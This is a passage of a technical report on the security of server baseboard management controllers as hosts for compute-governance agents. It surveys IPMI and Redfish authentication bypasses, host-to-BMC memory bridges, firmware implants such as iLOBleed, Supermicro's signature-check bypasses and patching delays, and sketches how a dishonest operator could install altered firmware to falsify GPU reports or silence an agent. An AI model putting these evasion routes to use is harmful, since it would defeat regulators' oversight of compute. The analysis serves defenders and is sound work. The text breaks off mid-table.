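One of the oldest flaws is part of the IPMI 2.0 standard. When someone starts to log in over the network, the BMC sends them a value calculated from the account's password before it has authenticated them. An attacker can record that value and test password guesses against it on another computer. Those guesses never reach the BMC, so they don't cause it to lock the account. The attacker needs a network route to the BMC and a valid username, and gains access to the account if its password is weak enough to guess.

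The security researcher Dan Farmer published this flaw in 2013, and Moore notes that every BMC that follows the standard still has it. Dell calls it "an inherent problem with the specification", according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login*. Farmer also reported a login mode that switches authentication off, so a valid username is enough. Some BMCs accept a login with no username. An administrator can disable both, but the only complete fix for the password flaw is to turn off IPMI over the network.

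The same design forces the BMC to store passwords in a recoverable form, because the calculation uses the original password. Moore found that Lenovo keeps the key that encrypts these passwords in a secure chip on each board, whereas Supermicro builds one key into the firmware for all its boards. Supermicro made a similar mistake with its older licence keys. A relying party that polls many BMCs should therefore give its account a different random password on each one.

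Redfish has had serious flaws too. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware with the maximum severity score of 10. MegaRAC trusts requests from the host, and an attacker on the network could fake such a request. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* explains that this gave the attacker full administrative access without a password. The attacker could then tamper with firmware, restart servers endlessly or damage hardware by raising its voltage. Eclypsium sells firmware security products, so it has a reason to stress the worst outcomes, but restarting servers is an ordinary BMC function.

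On 25 June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, the first BMC flaw to be listed there. CISA cited evidence of active exploitation, and according to Eclypsium, the agency checks outside reports before it lists a flaw. Federal agencies had until 16 July to act. NIST, the US standards agency that keeps the public record, lists MegaRAC SP-X versions 12 before 12.7 and 13 before 13.5 as affected, along with several NetApp products.

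AMI had fixed a similar bypass in 2023, and SecurityWeek reported that it was unclear whether the new flaw came from an incomplete fix. According to Moore, attackers, including a ransomware group, were already using BMC flaws to break into systems in 2017 and 2018, before the listing.

Cisco disclosed another authentication bypass in 2026, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. According to runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities*, an attacker with no account could change any user's password on Cisco's BMC, including an administrator's. The attacker could then lock out the operator or, just as easily, a relying party's collector.

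The recent flaws in OpenBMC matter most for a governance agent because so many manufacturers build on it. On 15 September 2026, Moore's company, runZero, disclosed critical flaws in how OpenBMC handles IPMI that let an attacker bypass authentication and gain higher privileges. runZero found them during a wider study, and its *Lights Out BMC Research* also lists affected products from Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu. The flaws may differ between vendors, and runZero is holding back technical details until the vendors have had time to respond.

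Moore classes many of the IPMI bypasses as "state confusion". An IPMI login is a series of messages that must arrive in a fixed order, with a different check at each step. Some BMCs fail to track which checks they have completed, or compare the caller's proof with the wrong secret. The caller then gets an administrator's session without knowing a password.

Other flaws let attackers misuse sessions that a legitimate user has opened. Moore found that BMCs running three vendors' firmware would accept an unprotected command in a session set up to use encryption. On two of them, the attacker has to be on the network path between the BMC and the user, while on the third the attacker only has to be able to reach the BMC. The command runs with the rights of whoever opened the session. Monitoring software often keeps sessions open for a long time, so a collector that polled over IPMI would regularly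 give attackers sessions to misuse. The collector should use Redfish instead, and its account should have as few privileges as possible.

### From the host

An attacker who controls the host's operating system can often control the BMC without any BMC password. Moore describes several routes:

| Route from the host | What it gives | Can anyone close it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The in-band IPMI channel, as OpenBMC handles it | Administrator rights, including the power to add accounts and change passwords | Partly, with an optional filter that allows only listed commands |
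| HPE's own channel between the host and iLO | Full Redfish administration without logging in | Moore advises blocking the host drivers that use it |
| The memory bridges in ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500 | Reading and writing any part of the BMC's memory | Yes, the BMC's firmware can switch each bridge off |

The IPMI and HPE channels are intended features that let an administrator set up a new server or recover one whose BMC password nobody remembers. OpenBMC gives every command on the IPMI channel administrator privileges because the channel has no login of its own. Lenovo's firmware lets the owner choose a lower privilege level.

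The memory bridges, four hardware paths between the host and the BMC's internal memory, are more serious. ASPEED shipped both chips with the bridges enabled. Smith, Jeffery and Stanley disclosed the problem in January 2019 as CVE-2019-6260. A person with root access to the host can use the bridges to reach the memory where the BMC's copy of Linux runs, and the controller for the flash chip that stores its firmware. Account permissions on the BMC don't prevent this, because the bridges bypass its operating system. According to Moore, affected products continued to ship for years after the disclosure.

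For most companies, these routes are a second-stage risk, because an intruder has to break into the host first, and by then the company has already lost control of the server. But the operator of a governed server has root access to the host from the first day, so it doesn't need a stolen password, an exposed network port or an accomplice. It also has plenty of time to experiment on a spare machine.

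An operator normally has an administrator account on the BMC, so the IPMI and HPE channels may add little to what it can already do. They would matter if a relying party tried to take that account away. For example, a regulator might allow the operator only a limited BMC account, to stop it from deleting the agent's settings. If the BMC had an unfiltered IPMI channel, the operator could create a new administrator account from the host and regain administrator access.

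The bridges would matter even if the operator kept its account. Even if no BMC user could access an agent's signing key, the key might be readable in memory through a bridge while the agent was using it. Keeping the key in a TPM would prevent this, but an operator who can change the agent's memory could still alter a GPU count just before the TPM signs it. Secure boot might not detect the change either, because it checks the firmware when the BMC starts and the change happens afterwards.

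A manufacturer could greatly reduce this risk by switching off the bridges in signed firmware and filtering the IPMI channel in a way that the operator can't reverse. It probably couldn't remove the channel, because Arm's requirements still include it. A relying party should ask for evidence of both settings on each server model before it trusts an agent there. Older servers built on the AST2400 and AST2500 need the most care. Moore doesn't list the AST2600 among the chips with the exposed bridges.

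Some cloud providers rent out "bare-metal" servers, on which the customer controls the whole host, as an operator would. Moore reports that these providers disable the in-band channel because it would otherwise give customers access to the BMC. An operator under investigation would not have the providers' commercial reason to disable it.

### From limited or delegated access

In July 2026, IBM fixed a flaw in the OpenBMC firmware on its Power servers. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) says that the flaw, CVE-2026-7868, let read-only users make themselves administrators. This made read-only accounts an unsafe way to let outsiders poll the affected BMCs. The flaw was in the BMC's web interface, so turning off IPMI would not have helped. It affected 15 models from the Power10 and Power11 generations, and IBM told customers to check their account lists after installing the fix.

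IBM scored this flaw at 6.5, well below the bypasses that need no login, but it could be a larger problem for a governance scheme. If a regulator held read-only accounts on 1,250 servers and someone stole the passwords, the thief could become an administrator on every server with the flaw. Operators could reasonably refuse such accounts, or insist that the regulator's collector connect through a gateway that passes only certain requests.

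Moore's study suggests that even ordinary permissions can allow more than their names imply. Six vendors' firmware registers a group of commands for AMD processors as open to accounts at the "User" level, the lowest that vendors normally assign. Some of these commands can change the processor's power and temperature limits. Moore cautions that a particular device may enforce a stricter level than the one registered. A relying party can test what is enforced by trying a few forbidden changes with its own account on a machine the operator has set aside.

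Delegation through other software can fail in a similar way. OpenStack is open-source software for running a cloud, and its Ironic service installs and manages physical servers, often by sending commands to their BMCs. Ironic normally lets only system administrators send raw IPMI commands, which it passes on without interpreting. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026), published on 8 July, describes a way around that restriction. A user with permission to deploy a server could include raw commands among the deployment steps, and Ironic would send them to that server's BMC. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54423* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.2.

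The BMC may have worked correctly in that case. It received commands from Ironic, which had a valid account, and had no way to detect that a customer had written them. An agent on the BMC would have the same difficulty. OpenStack's fix blocks raw commands in some deployment methods, and OpenStack warned that this could break cloud routines that rely on those commands.

An earlier Ironic flaw let a project manager with delegated control of a server run commands on the machine that manages that server, according to OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-008* (2026). Such a machine usually holds login details for many BMCs. The flaw affected only clouds that had turned on certain remote-console options, which are off by default.

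On a locked-down BMC, an administrator can change settings and install signed firmware but can't run arbitrary programs. When the administrator is the operator, a flaw that bypasses this limit gives the operator the root access that the manufacturer withheld to protect the agent.

Vendors disclosed two such flaws in the summer of 2026. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* describes one that lets an administrator run unintended commands on the BMC through a badly checked setting. The red team at CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, found the flaw and got it fixed by reporting it, so at least one large operator of AI servers has staff who can find flaws of this kind. Lutra Security's *IBM OpenBMC Code Execution* (2026) describes the other flaw, in IBM's Power10 firmware, where an administrator could under some conditions run any code through the update process.

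Every IBM Power10 release in which read-only users could become administrators also had the update flaw, so a read-only user might have been able to exploit one and then the other to run code on the BMC. One of the releases that IBM recommended in July as a fix for the first flaw was on the August list of releases with the second.

### Two audits of BMC firmware

Single disclosures don't show whether BMC firmware is unusually weak or just gets a lot of attention. Two audits give a better idea. Nvidia's covered one supplier in depth, and Moore's was a quicker look at dozens of suppliers.

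Nvidia has a team that attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the team examined an AMI firmware package that is common in data centres. The team had no source code, so it reverse-engineered a copy of the firmware taken from a device. It found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine of them. Two team members presented the work at the DEF CON security conference in 2023.

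The team confirmed the firmware still had the IPMI password flaw from 2013. The BMC also took slightly longer to reject partly correct usernames, so the team could work out valid ones. This weakens the usual advice to choose an obscure username. Another flaw let an attacker run code on the BMC before logging in. The team says exploiting it was not difficult because the firmware lacked several standard protections against memory errors, including some that ordinary computers have routinely had for many years.

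They then used the BMC's remote console to change how the host started, which gave them a command line on the host without a password. Secure Boot, which makes the host check its startup software, was off on that machine. The team also found that the BMC could write to the chip that stores the host's startup settings, and confirmed by experiment that this could turn Secure Boot off. A compromised BMC can therefore put the host's data at risk, and an operator would have to weigh that risk before accepting anyone else's code on the BMC. Nvidia reported the flaws to AMI, which prepared fixes for all its customers.

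Moore's 2026 study covered far more firmware, with language models doing much of the reading. It went through four stages:

1. Moore collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and unpacked them. For 33 of the vendors, ordinary tools were enough to recover a complete filesystem.
2. Software translated the programs back into readable code. Language models searched the code for possible flaws and then tried to disprove each one. Most of these leads failed.
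3. Moore ran the surviving leads in emulation where possible. Six complete firmware images, from four vendors, started on an emulated AST2600, and this work produced two authentication bypasses.
4. Moore tested some of the flaws on nine physical servers, covering five models from two vendors.

The result was 123 confirmed findings in products from 31 vendors, and 35 draft advisories for eight of those vendors. Moore rated nine findings critical, 14 high, and the other 100 medium, low or informational. Twenty of the findings are in Lantronix and Eaton products that aren't BMCs but other remote-management gear, such as console servers and power devices. The physical tests covered only two vendors, so the evidence for the rest comes mostly from emulation and reading code.

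Attackers need a login to exploit most of the findings, but four chains of flaws, in three vendors' software, give an attacker without a login administrator access. TechSpot points out that attackers can use a bypass to get in and then exploit a flaw that requires an account. An operator already has an account and can skip the first step. For a relying party that distrusts the operator, the findings that require an administrator's login are therefore often more worrying, even though Moore's ratings and the public scores for them tend to be lower.

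Moore summarises the chains as often reaching administrator or root access, with control of the firmware "tough" and control of the host harder still. This is mildly encouraging for the host's security but less so for an agent's, because the agent runs as a program on the BMC and anyone with root access there could already control it.

The study used 38 billion tokens (the units of text that language models process) in a month, with only about 5% spent on unpacking and analysing the firmware and half on measuring devices across the internet. Moore gave eight models the same piece of HPE's iLO4 firmware, with 12 issues to find. All eight found the same six issues, but two others were each found by only one model. Some models also reported security checks that weren't in the code. Models have improved quickly, so a later study of the same firmware would probably find more issues. A vendor could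 also run such a study, and a relying party could reasonably require this before approving a BMC for governance use.

Some of what Moore's team found was already public. *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026) describes a flaw in Lenovo's firmware that gave root access and had received a CVE number in 2024.

### What open source code changes

Because OpenBMC's code is public, a relying party such as a regulator or treaty inspector could read the code that handles power and logins, pay for its own audit and see exactly how a fix works. With closed firmware, it would have to rely on the vendor's account or do what Nvidia's team did.

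But public code has not prevented serious flaws. In 2021, Google's researchers found that crafted IPMI messages could bypass authentication in OpenBMC 2.9 and give an attacker full control, according to Vulners. That flaw also scored 10. OpenBMC's developers fixed it in public, yet Moore found new bypasses in the project's IPMI handling five years later. Moore knows of no other published flaw at this level of the protocol between 2013 and 2026, which suggests that few people were looking.

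Keeping the source code closed hasn't protected BMCs well either. Nvidia's team found 18 flaws without it, and most vendors' firmware could be opened with ordinary tools. HPE's unusual format needed a specially written loader, which slowed Moore's work but didn't stop it. Language models have made this kind of analysis easier, which reduces whatever protection secrecy gave.

Products based on OpenBMC can also differ from the public code. A manufacturer may replace the IPMI program, add its own features or ship a version that is several years old, so a product might lack some of the public code's flaws and have others of its own. IBM's July bulletin, for example, covers only IBM's own firmware versions. A relying party that audited the public code would still need to find out how the firmware on a given server differed from it, ideally by building the same image and comparing the two.

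Shared closed code spreads flaws as widely as shared open code does. One mistake in AMI's firmware reached every manufacturer that had bought the code. OpenBMC's practical advantage is that someone other than the vendor can write a fix, but whoever holds the signing keys still decides whether a server will accept it.

### What each kind of flaw would do to an agent

An attacker might stop an agent from reporting, make it send false reports, or use the BMC's control of power to harm the site. Which of these the attacker can do depends largely on the access the flaw gives.

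| Kind of flaw | What the attacker needs | Main danger to an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IPMI password data before login | A network route, a username and a weak password | Whatever the guessed account allows |
| Authentication bypass, as in MegaRAC, Cisco's BMC and OpenBMC | A network route | Silence, and misuse of power control |
| Denial of service | A network route | Silence |
| Host channels that need no password | Root access to the host | Silence, and loss of any limits on the operator's account |
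| ASPEED memory bridges | Root access to the host, and an older chip with the bridges on | False reports and stolen keys |
| Read-only or delegated users who gain more rights | A limited account | Silence, and misuse of power control |
| Administrators who can run their own code | An administrator's account, which the operator has | False reports |

**Cutting off a BMC's reports** takes attackers the least skill. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on CVE-2026-7254 describes a flaw that let anyone on the network disrupt the BMC's web service without logging in. Its severity score was only 5.3 because the host keeps running. A collector that polls through that service would receive nothing. An agent that runs on the BMC and sends its own reports might be unaffected, unless the attack also used up the controller's memory or processor time.

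If a server shuts down when its BMC can't renew its lease, an attacker who can keep the BMC from communicating can eventually stop the host. Weekly leases with three days' grace would give an alert operator at least 6.5 days to respond, as in an outage at the issuer, but a one-day lease with no grace period would leave only 12 to 24 hours. The shorter the lease, the more seriously the operator has to take flaws that could otherwise wait for the next maintenance window.

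**False reports** require more access. An ordinary administrator can delete an agent's account or block its messages, but shouldn't be able to change what it signs, as someone who can run code on the BMC or write to its memory could. For instance, a careful operator that had moved 40 of its 10,000 GPUs could have the agent repeat those 40 serial numbers from an old inventory and report everything else truthfully. Signatures made by the GPUs would expose the substitution, because the BMC doesn't hold their keys. Power readings carry no such signature, so a relying party would have to check them against a meter outside the server.

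Anyone who gains an administrator's session on a BMC can already switch off its server, even if the BMC runs no agent. Eclypsium warns that attackers could also restart servers in a loop, which operators might be unable to stop without going to the machines.

A badly designed agent could make such an attack easier if attackers broke into a shared issuer or exploited flaws in the agent's own code. The agent would be safer if it opened connections to the issuer itself and accepted no incoming ones, since most of the network attacks described here begin with a message sent to a service listening on the BMC.

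The likely attackers also differ. An operator has little reason to shut down its own servers, but it may want an agent to stop reporting or send false reports. A criminal group or hostile state would probably care more about controlling the servers' power. Closing the BMC's network ports to outsiders helps against these groups but does almost nothing to stop the operator.

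## Firmware implants and failed signature checks

A firmware implant is malicious code hidden in a device's firmware, where it survives a reinstallation of the operating system. An attacker who breaks into a BMC may install one to keep access. An operator who wanted to falsify a governance agent's reports would similarly need altered firmware that keeps running while appearing to be the vendor's own.

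### iLOBleed

On 28 December 2021, the Tehran security company Amnpardaz reported an implant, which it named iLOBleed, in the firmware of HPE's iLO 4 controllers. It was the first implant reported in iLO. Amnpardaz had been investigating incidents involving it since 2020, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* notes that all of the incidents were in Iran. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers, but Amnpardaz thought the cost of the work suggested a sophisticated group.

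The attackers had added their own module to the iLO firmware and used it to wipe the server's disks. The module repeated the wipe at intervals, so an administrator who reinstalled the operating system would have the disks wiped again. Amnpardaz considered the wiping a blunder, since destroying data draws attention to malware that was expensive to build and hard to find.

The implant also blocked firmware upgrades. When an administrator tried to install a new version, the upgrade appeared to finish normally, with the expected messages and log entries. According to SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers*, the web console then displayed the new version number, although the old firmware and the implant were still in place.

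The visible clue was the login page, which HPE had redesigned between versions. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces a screenshot of an infected controller that gives its version as 2.55 but has the login page design of version 2.30. The difference mattered because versions before 2.53 had a serious flaw, which the Canadian government had warned about in CCIRC's *HP security bulletin* (2017). The attackers could have hidden the clue by copying the newer page, and Amnpardaz warned that they might do so in future.

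HPE (2022) responded on 6 January that the implant affected only iLO 4 and relied on a flaw it had patched in 2017. It told customers to install that update. In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's support forum, someone from Amnpardaz replied that patching was not enough:

- If the server is already infected, the implant fakes the upgrade.
- If the server is clean and up to date, an attacker can install an older version, infect it and then make it look current again.
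- The newer iLO 5 has a setting that prevents downgrades, but it is off by default.
- Owners had no trusted way to check which firmware a server was running.

HPE was right that the flaw was old, but its advice helped only servers that were not yet infected, and an attacker could still downgrade the firmware on those. The risk was also foreseeable. Gazet, Perigaud and Czarny, who found the 2017 flaw, had gone on to study whether iLO could resist a long-term compromise of its firmware (*Subverting your server through its BMC*, 2018).

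Amnpardaz later released an open-source scanner that copies the firmware out of the controller and compares it with a list of genuine versions, according to Padvish, the company's security brand. This comparison is much better evidence than a version number because it examines the firmware itself. But if the copy has to pass through the infected controller, a more sophisticated implant might supply a clean one. An inspector would get a more reliable copy by reading the flash chip directly.

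If a relying party collected version numbers from 1,250 servers with an implant like this, every BMC would appear up to date. The version number comes from the firmware being checked, so it is useful for finding careless operators but not dishonest ones.

### Cloudborne

Bare-metal cloud servers pass from one customer to the next. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) describes a weakness in this arrangement that the company named Cloudborne. Eclypsium tested it on SoftLayer, part of IBM's cloud:

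1. The researchers rented a Supermicro server and recorded its serial number. They picked a data centre that seemed to have few servers of that type, which improved their chances of getting the same one again.
2. They changed a single bit, inside a comment in a text file, in a copy of the BMC's firmware and installed the altered copy. They also created an extra administrator account on the BMC.
3. They returned the server, and IBM prepared it for the next customer.
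4. They kept requesting servers until they received one with the same serial number.

IBM's process had removed the extra account but left the altered firmware, the BMC's logs and its root password in place. The server already had the newest BMC firmware on Supermicro's website when the test began. Eclypsium says any customer could have made the change without hacking skills.

The test showed that changed firmware could remain on a server after a customer left, but it did not show that a working implant would go unnoticed, because the altered bit did nothing. IBM rated the problem low severity, citing the BMC's limited processing power and memory in a notice that Symmetrical Data Security's *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019) reprints. Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10 because a BMC has more control over the server than the host's operating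 system does. Eclypsium's view is more relevant to a governance agent, since replacing a few serial numbers in a report takes almost no processing power.

Eclypsium first told IBM about the problem in September 2018. IBM announced a fix on 25 February 2019, the day before Eclypsium published. SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component* describes the fix as a firmware update, and Tech Monitor refers to IBM rewriting the firmware on its BMCs. Eclypsium said it still had unauthorised access on the morning of 26 February, so IBM may not have fixed every server by then.

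An Eclypsium executive told Data Center Knowledge that the problem could happen at any cloud provider, not just IBM. Moore says bare-metal providers now disable the in-band channel, which closes one route for installing altered firmware.

Rewriting the firmware between customers is a sensible precaution, but if the provider uses the BMC's own update function, an implant like iLOBleed could fake the update. The provider would need to write to the flash chip by another route, or have a separate security chip check the flash before the BMC starts, as on the Lenovo and Cloudflare card.

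### How signed firmware should work

The altered image in Eclypsium's test installed without trouble, so that server had no effective signature check. Signed firmware is meant to prevent this:

1. **Signing.** The vendor calculates a hash of the firmware, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the firmware does. It signs the hash with a private key and includes the signature in the image.
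2. **The check at update.** An administrator uploads the image. The BMC calculates the hash again and checks the signature with a public key stored in its current firmware. It writes the new image to flash only if the signature matches.
3. **The check at boot.** Each time the BMC starts, each stage of its software checks the next before running it, as in the AST2600's secure boot.

An update check can't detect firmware written to the flash some other way, such as through ASPEED's memory bridges or with a programming device attached to the chip. A boot check can detect it, because it examines the firmware already on the flash, but only in the stages it covers.

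The security of the update check also depends on which software performs it. On HPE's iLO 5, the boot sequence runs from code in the chip through two bootloaders to the kernel and then to ordinary programs. Black Hat's *HPE iLO5 Firmware Security* (2021) shows that one of these programs checks the signatures on updates and writes the updates to flash. An attacker who controlled that program could skip the check, leaving only the boot check to catch altered firmware.

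### Supermicro's three rounds of fixes

Supermicro's BMCs checked signatures on firmware updates, but the check had a design flaw. A firmware image contains several regions, such as the bootloader, the kernel and the main filesystem, and a table in the image lists which regions the signature covers. The BMC relied on that table before verifying it. An attacker could therefore prepare an image whose table pointed the check to genuine, signed content while the BMC installed different code.

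Alexander Tereshkin, of the Nvidia team that audited AMI's firmware, found the original flaw, and Supermicro disclosed it in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how the security company Binarly bypassed Supermicro's fix, and reports a similar flaw in a different version of the check on other Supermicro boards. Supermicro fixed both problems, but Binarly bypassed both new fixes, one of which had removed the restrictions added in the first fix.

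| Flaw | Disclosed | What it was | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | The original flaw in the update check | BMC administrator |
| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | A way around the fix for CVE-2024-10237 | BMC administrator |
| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | A similar flaw in another version of the check | BMC administrator |
| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | A way around the fix for CVE-2025-7937 | BMC administrator |
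| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | A way around the fix for CVE-2025-6198 | BMC administrator |

All five flaws have a severity score of 7.2. A flaw with the same effects that needed no login would score 9.8 under the same formula. Supermicro's January 2026 advisory lists more than 100 products, including motherboards from four generations. Supermicro says it knows of no malicious use of the two flaws the advisory covers.

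The boot check failed to catch the altered firmware on at least one board, the X13SEM-F, which Supermicro advertises as having a hardware root of trust. In Binarly's test, the board ran a modified kernel because the boot check covered only the bootloader. Binarly had also reported that this board used test keys to check parts of the firmware at boot. According to Ivanov, Supermicro answered in part that a separate check used the proper keys. CVE-2025-6198 then showed that the separate check could also fail.

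Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, reviewed the January 2026 fixes on two boards and concluded that they work. The fixes also stop an administrator from going back to the vulnerable versions, which Binarly could still do on the X13SEM-F a few months earlier. But Ivanov points out that Supermicro kept the same signing keys, so the old vulnerable images still have valid signatures and only the new restrictions keep them out. Ivanov's other concern is that on the X13SEM-F, these restrictions run in the BMC's ordinary operating system rather than in the more protected environment where the original check runs, so someone with root access to the BMC might be able to bypass them.

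Other vendors also have weak checks. Moore found one whose firmware updates seemed to have only a checksum, and another whose BMC read the public key from a file that a user could replace.

### When the administrator installs the altered firmware

In Binarly's description of CVE-2025-12007, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, a hypothetical attacker tricks an administrator into installing a malicious image. This threat model is reasonable for an ordinary company because its administrators don't want to compromise their own servers.

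An operator subject to compute governance may want to install altered firmware, and it already has the administrator account needed to do so. It could prepare one image that reports 40 missing GPUs as present, or ignores an expired lease, and install it on every server of the same model with its normal update tools. Finding a flaw like Supermicro's takes skill, but the operator only has to do it once.

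An update check by the BMC is therefore weak evidence that an agent is intact. The operator probably couldn't have installed altered firmware unless the check had a flaw, but Supermicro's had one for at least a year after the first disclosure. The relying party also learns the result only from the BMC, and altered firmware could falsely report a successful check, just as iLOBleed falsely reported successful upgrades.

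The signature check is still worth having. It protects an honest operator from outsiders, and it forces a dishonest operator to find a flaw or tamper with the hardware instead of just uploading its own image. That may be enough for a chip seller whose customers want future supply. An export-control authority or a treaty inspector would need evidence from outside the BMC's software, such as attestation by a separate security chip.

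Even a sound signature check covers only firmware. Moore found that one vendor's BMCs accept unsigned settings backups, which can make the BMC run extra code each time it starts. The technique worked on about four generations of hardware, and a reset doesn't remove the code. The firmware itself stays unchanged, so comparing it with the vendor's image wouldn't detect the code. A relying party would also have to check the BMC's writable storage.

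Past flaws also affect servers that now have the fix. An operator could have installed altered firmware on one of the affected Supermicro boards during 2025, and that firmware could fake the January 2026 update. A relying party that wants to put an agent on such a board today therefore can't ensure that the altered firmware is gone by asking the operator to install the latest version. Someone the relying party trusts would have to write the vendor's firmware directly to the flash chip, or the operator would have to replace the BMC with one it had never possessed before.

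## How quickly BMC fleets are patched

A fix for a BMC flaw protects a server only after the operator installs it, and several companies may have to act first. The firmware's author writes the fix. Each server brand adds it to its own version of the firmware, then tests and signs a release for every affected model. The operator works out which of its servers need the release and schedules the installation. Until the operator installs the release on a server, anyone who knows about the flaw can use it against an agent there.

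### From AMI's fix to the last brand

The 2025 flaw that let attackers into AMI's MegaRAC firmware without a password is unusually well documented. AMI released its fix on 11 March. Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025) covers the server brands' patching over the next six weeks. NetApp (2025), whose storage systems use MegaRAC, kept a dated record of its own progress, and Gigabyte's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) lists the fixed version for each type of board.

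HPE was among the first brands to release a fix, but sources give different dates. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray XD670 Servers* (2025) named the fixed version on 18 March, and Network World gives 20 March. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *HPE security advisory (AV25-205)* (2025) dates HPE's advisory to 9 April, which may be the date of a later revision.

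| Date in 2025 | Days after AMI's fix | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 March | 0 | AMI releases its fix to server brands |
| By 18 March | 7 | HPE names fixed firmware for the Cray XD670, a server used for AI |
| 28 March | 17 | NetApp publishes its first notice |
| 17 April | 37 | Lenovo releases its fix |
| 25 April | 45 | Gigabyte lists its fixed versions |
| 15 May | 65 | NetApp decides not to fix two older product families |
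| 25 June | 106 | The US government reports that attackers are using the flaw |
| 16 July | 127 | Deadline for US federal agencies |
| 30 July | 141 | NetApp releases its fix for StorageGRID, a storage product |

A firmware file can carry a date much earlier than the day operators can first get it. Cyware's *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray Servers Poses Authentication Bypass Threat* (2025) dates HPE's fixed firmware to 29 January, almost six weeks before AMI's announcement. But Eclypsium, which found the flaw, still treated an older, vulnerable version as HPE's latest in its write-up. Asus's files were dated between 12 and 28 March, but Network World saw them appear only in late April.

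Some of the delay came from working out which products had the flaw. NetApp revised its list four times before settling it on 23 April. HPE uses its own iLO firmware on ProLiant servers but MegaRAC on some other lines. Network World names Supermicro among MegaRAC's users, but Thomas-Krenn, which sells Supermicro-based servers, states in *Safety instructions for AMI MegaRAC SPx CVE-2024-54085* that those systems are unaffected. A relying party would therefore need a list of affected boards from each manufacturer, since the brand alone doesn't show whether a server has the flaw.

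Other fixes have taken far longer. Lighttpd's developers fixed a flaw in their web server, which many BMCs use, in August 2018 but didn't publish an advisory. AMI's developers overlooked the fix, and Intel and Lenovo products still lacked it in April 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Intel and Lenovo BMCs Contain Unpatched Lighttpd Server Flaw* (2024). An advisory from NetApp (2023) on two AMI flaws disclosed in January 2023 still had "interim" status in October 2024. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in HPE Cloudline CL4150 Gen10 Server* (2025) covers another AMI flaw 25 months after its disclosure, although HPE may have had a fix earlier.

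### Why operators wait

Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* describes patching these flaws as "a non-trivial exercise, requiring device downtime". On many servers the host can keep running while the BMC restarts, but the operator loses remote control for a few minutes and an agent on the BMC stops reporting. Other updates also require a host restart.

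Updating BMCs takes up little computing time. If each update took every host offline for half an hour, a site with 10,000 GPUs would lose 5,000 GPU-hours per update. With three updates a year, it would lose about 0.02% of its annual capacity. Timing is a bigger problem, because taking servers offline in turn would repeatedly interrupt a training run that uses all of them. An operator might reasonably wait for the run to finish, which could take three months.

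Operators also worry that an update will disable a server. A failed update can leave a BMC unable to start, and someone then has to go to the machine. If one update in a thousand failed, a site with 1,250 servers would expect one or two such visits each time it updated them all. A lease makes a failed update worse, because a BMC that can't start can't renew the lease. Honest operators would probably test updates for longer on servers with a power gate, unless the issuer gave them a way to report a failed update and keep the host running.

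BMC updates usually come through the manufacturer's own tools, separately from updates to the host's operating system. A company with several brands of server may need a different tool for each. It may also have to ask the manufacturer about the firmware it is running. Cloudflare contacted Quanta, one of its suppliers, about an earlier set of BMC flaws and learned that only some of its firmware versions were vulnerable. Cloudflare then tested the fix before deploying it.

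Eclypsium says that new equipment almost always ships with old firmware, so a governance scheme should check a new server's firmware version before registering it.

### What the internet scans measured

Nobody seems to have published a patching curve for BMCs, which would show the share of servers with a given fix after 30, 60 or 90 days. One reason is that outsiders often can't read a BMC's firmware version. In July 2025, Censys' *July 2 Advisory* counted 4,110 internet-exposed devices that probably ran MegaRAC, judging by their certificates, but couldn't determine which had the fix. Eclypsium had found only about 1,000 exposed devices a few months earlier with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected equipment, so the count depends heavily on the method.

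The larger scans mainly measure the IPMI password flaw from 2013, which no patch can fix. They therefore show whether operators follow old advice to isolate BMCs and turn IPMI off, and are much weaker evidence of how quickly operators install fixes.

In July 2026, the data-centre security company Lava reported 36,872 BMCs that were reachable over IPMI from the public internet. About two-thirds of them (24,650) gave out password-derived data before login, according to *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026). HPE and Supermicro give each server its own factory password, but Lava could recover HPE's in under a minute and Supermicro's in about an hour, according to *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces* (Mitchell, 2026). New exposed BMCs kept appearing during the study, and some interfaces displayed ransom notes.

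Moore published a broader survey in August, with one sample from the public internet and another from inside companies. For the internet sample, Moore combined Shodan searches with a scan for IPMI across all IPv4 internet addresses, then probed the devices on 63 ports. Of the 126,151 that answered, Moore judged 22% to be decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers. The company sample covers 130,448 devices at companies that use runZero's software. Kerner (2026) describes both samples in *Out of band, out of mind*.

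Moore's totals differ slightly between tables. The figures below come from "External vs Internal Exposure", except those in the last two rows, which come from a companion table with the same totals.

| | Public internet | Inside companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
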